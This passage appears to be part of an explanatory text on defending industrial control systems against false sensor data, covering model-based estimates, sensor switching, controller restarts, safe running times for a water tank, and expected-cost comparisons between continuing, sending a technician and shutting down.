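The controller can replace a suspect gauge's reading with the model's estimate. Cárdenas and colleagues tested this in a simulation of a chemical reactor with a normal pressure of 2,700 kilopascals (kPa) and a safety limit of 3,000 kPa. When the adversary halved the pressure reading, the controller let the real pressure rise until it passed the limit about 23 hours into the run. In a second run, the system detected the attack at 10.7 hours and replaced the pressure reading with an estimate from a linear model, and the pressure stayed within the limit.

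They also tested the effect of false alarms by lowering the thresholds to a tenth of their usual values and running the reactor 1,000 times, for 40 hours each, without an attack. The highest pressure after a false alarm was 2,794 kPa, compared with 2,757 kPa in the runs at the usual thresholds, which had no alarms. The small difference is encouraging, but the reactor is slow and unusually stable. The team recommends using the estimate only as a temporary measure until a person investigates.

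Switching to another sensor is better if a trustworthy one exists, but the operator may switch off the genuine sensor and then rely entirely on the false one. *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) proposes keeping a running probability that each sensor is under attack, switching off the most suspect ones, and choosing commands that make the possible explanations for the readings easier to tell apart. Like voting among sensors, this depends on having enough genuine sensors left.

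If malware on the controller is altering the readings, restarting the controller from a clean copy of its program may help. *Combining Switching Mechanism with Re-Initialization and Anomaly Detection* (2024) proposes restarting on a timer, so that even an undetected attack ends at the next restart. A restart does not remove a false current in the gauge's wire, and an adversary may be able to break in again afterwards.

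A person can bring in evidence that no program has, but only if they have time and an independent way to measure the plant. An operator who takes manual control but sees only the same screen will act on the same false readings the program used. In the reactor, Cárdenas and colleagues estimate that people could take a couple of hours to respond. Other plants allow only minutes or less.

Shutting down removes the need for good readings only if the plant is safe when it stops. The tank is safe because its level stays fairly close to the mark with the pump off. An aircraft in flight or a patient's ventilator cannot be safely shut down in the same way.

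### How long the tank can run on the estimate

Suppose that the controller has just lost its gauge and still has a good estimate, with an error variance of 0.597. Without new readings, the variance changes only through the filter's prediction step:

V[k+1] = 0.81V[k] + 1.

The variance of the error rises towards 5.26, so the standard deviation never exceeds 2.3 cm. The estimate approaches zero within a few steps, because the controller keeps removing half of the estimated deviation and no new readings come in. After that, running this tank on the estimate is almost the same as switching the pump off.

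Other plants have less time. The table shows the number of steps until three standard deviations of the error exceed 10 cm, assuming the level must stay within 10 cm of the mark. Each row starts from the accuracy a Kalman filter would have achieved for that plant.

| What happens to a deviation without correction | Safe running time |
|---|---|
| It shrinks by a tenth at each step | No limit |
| It stays the same | 10 steps |
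| It grows by a tenth at each step | 5 steps |

The treatment plant's tank belongs in the second row, because its valve and pump move water at fixed rates whatever the level is.

"No limit" assumes the model remains correct. Three standard deviations come to 6.9 cm in the first row, which leaves 3.1 cm for anything the model leaves out. A steady, unexpected inflow of 0.31 cm per step would use up this margin. With a cross-section of 2 square metres and one step a minute, that is only about 6 litres a minute. Somebody should therefore check the level before the weather or the demand for liquid changes.

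The controller also has to decide where to start its estimate, because false readings may have corrupted the latest one by the time an alarm sounds. *A Data-Driven Approach To Preserve Safety and Reference Tracking* (2024) starts from the last measurement that must have been genuine, given the longest time the detector could take to raise the alarm, and calculates every state the plant could have reached since then.

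With the 10 cm offset, the controller's latest estimate puts the level 1.6 cm above the mark. The controller can instead start from an estimate made before the attack and run its model forward using the commands it has sent since. Those commands removed an average of 0.78 cm per step, so the model puts the level about 7.8 cm below the mark, which is correct on average. The standard deviation is again 2.3 cm, and the pump can start refilling the tank immediately.

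This works because old errors die away in the tank. If deviations grew by a tenth at each step, an estimate made by going back 40 steps would have a standard deviation of about a metre. The operator of such a plant needs a second sensor that is already working when the alarm sounds.

### When the alarm is the attack

Some adversaries want to set off an alarm. If the alarm automatically stops the plant, they can halt production with a single absurd reading, and they do not need a model of the plant, a recording of its sensor data or knowledge of the alarm threshold.

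*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) discusses this danger on a much larger scale. It considers how the United States could reassure rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. One speculative option is a mechanism that would lock or destroy important US assets if it detected an American first strike, which would give rivals a reason to fake evidence of one.

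Patell and Guest suggest that hiding a signal is often easier than faking one, because jamming may be enough to hide it, while a fake may need a valid authenticated message. They think faking may be easier for physical sensors such as radar and seismometers. The tank's pressure gauge resembles these sensors. Anyone who can disturb it can cause an alarm, but hiding a dangerous level requires supplying believable readings for as long as the danger lasts.

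Requiring two sensors to agree before a shutdown makes a false shutdown harder to cause, but it also makes a necessary shutdown easier to prevent, because an adversary has to silence only one sensor. If any two of three sensors can together trigger the shutdown, the adversary has to falsify two, whether to force the shutdown or prevent it.

### Choosing between the responses

The operator can compare responses by their expected cost, which is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability. Let p be the probability that an adversary is hiding a dangerous level. Suppose ignoring such an attack costs €500,000 in damage, a shutdown costs €20,000, and a technician's visit costs €1,000. Suppose also that if the tank runs on the estimate until the technician arrives, a hidden attack still causes the damage 2 per cent of the time, or 40 per cent of the time in a less stable plant.

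The test on 20 squared residuals raises an alarm in 55 per cent of windows under the offset attack and in 1 per cent of windows with no attack, so each alarm multiplies the odds of that attack by 55. If p starts at 1 in 10,000, one alarm raises it to about 0.55 per cent, and a second alarm in the next window raises it to about 23 per cent.

| Response | Cost before an alarm | Cost after one alarm | Cost after two alarms |
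|---|---|---|---|
| Continue as normal | €50 | €2,700 | €116,000 |
| Use the estimate and send a technician, in the tank | €1,000 | €1,100 | €3,300 |
| Use the estimate and send a technician, in the less stable plant | €1,000 | €2,100 | €47,000 |
| Shut down | €20,000 | €20,000 | €20,000 |

The cheapest response is to continue as normal until there is an alarm, and to send a technician after the first one. After a second alarm, the operator should shut down the less stable plant but keep the tank running on its estimate. Writing S for the cost of a shutdown, c for the visit, D for the damage and h for the chance that the damage happens before help arrives, a shutdown is cheaper than a visit when

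p > (S − c)/(hD).

For the less stable plant the limit is 9.5 per cent. For the tank the formula gives 190 per cent, so a shutdown is never worthwhile at these prices. If an overflow could kill someone, D would be far higher and a shutdown could become worthwhile.

These calculations use a fixed probability of an alarm, but an adversary who learns the rule can trigger alarms on purpose. One forced shutdown a week would cost the less stable plant about €1 million a year, as much as two of the accidents the rule is meant to prevent. A weekly visit from a technician would cost €52,000 a year. Before making a response automatic, the operator should therefore work out what it would cost if somebody triggered it every week. An automatic shutdown is easier to justify if it also requires evidence from a separate sensor, provided the plant can wait for that evidence.

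Repeated false alarms can also make a later attack easier. After several wasted visits, staff may raise the detector's threshold or switch it off, and the adversary can then falsify the readings with less risk of detection. Before changing the detector, staff should check the wire, the calibration table and the network for the source of the alarms.
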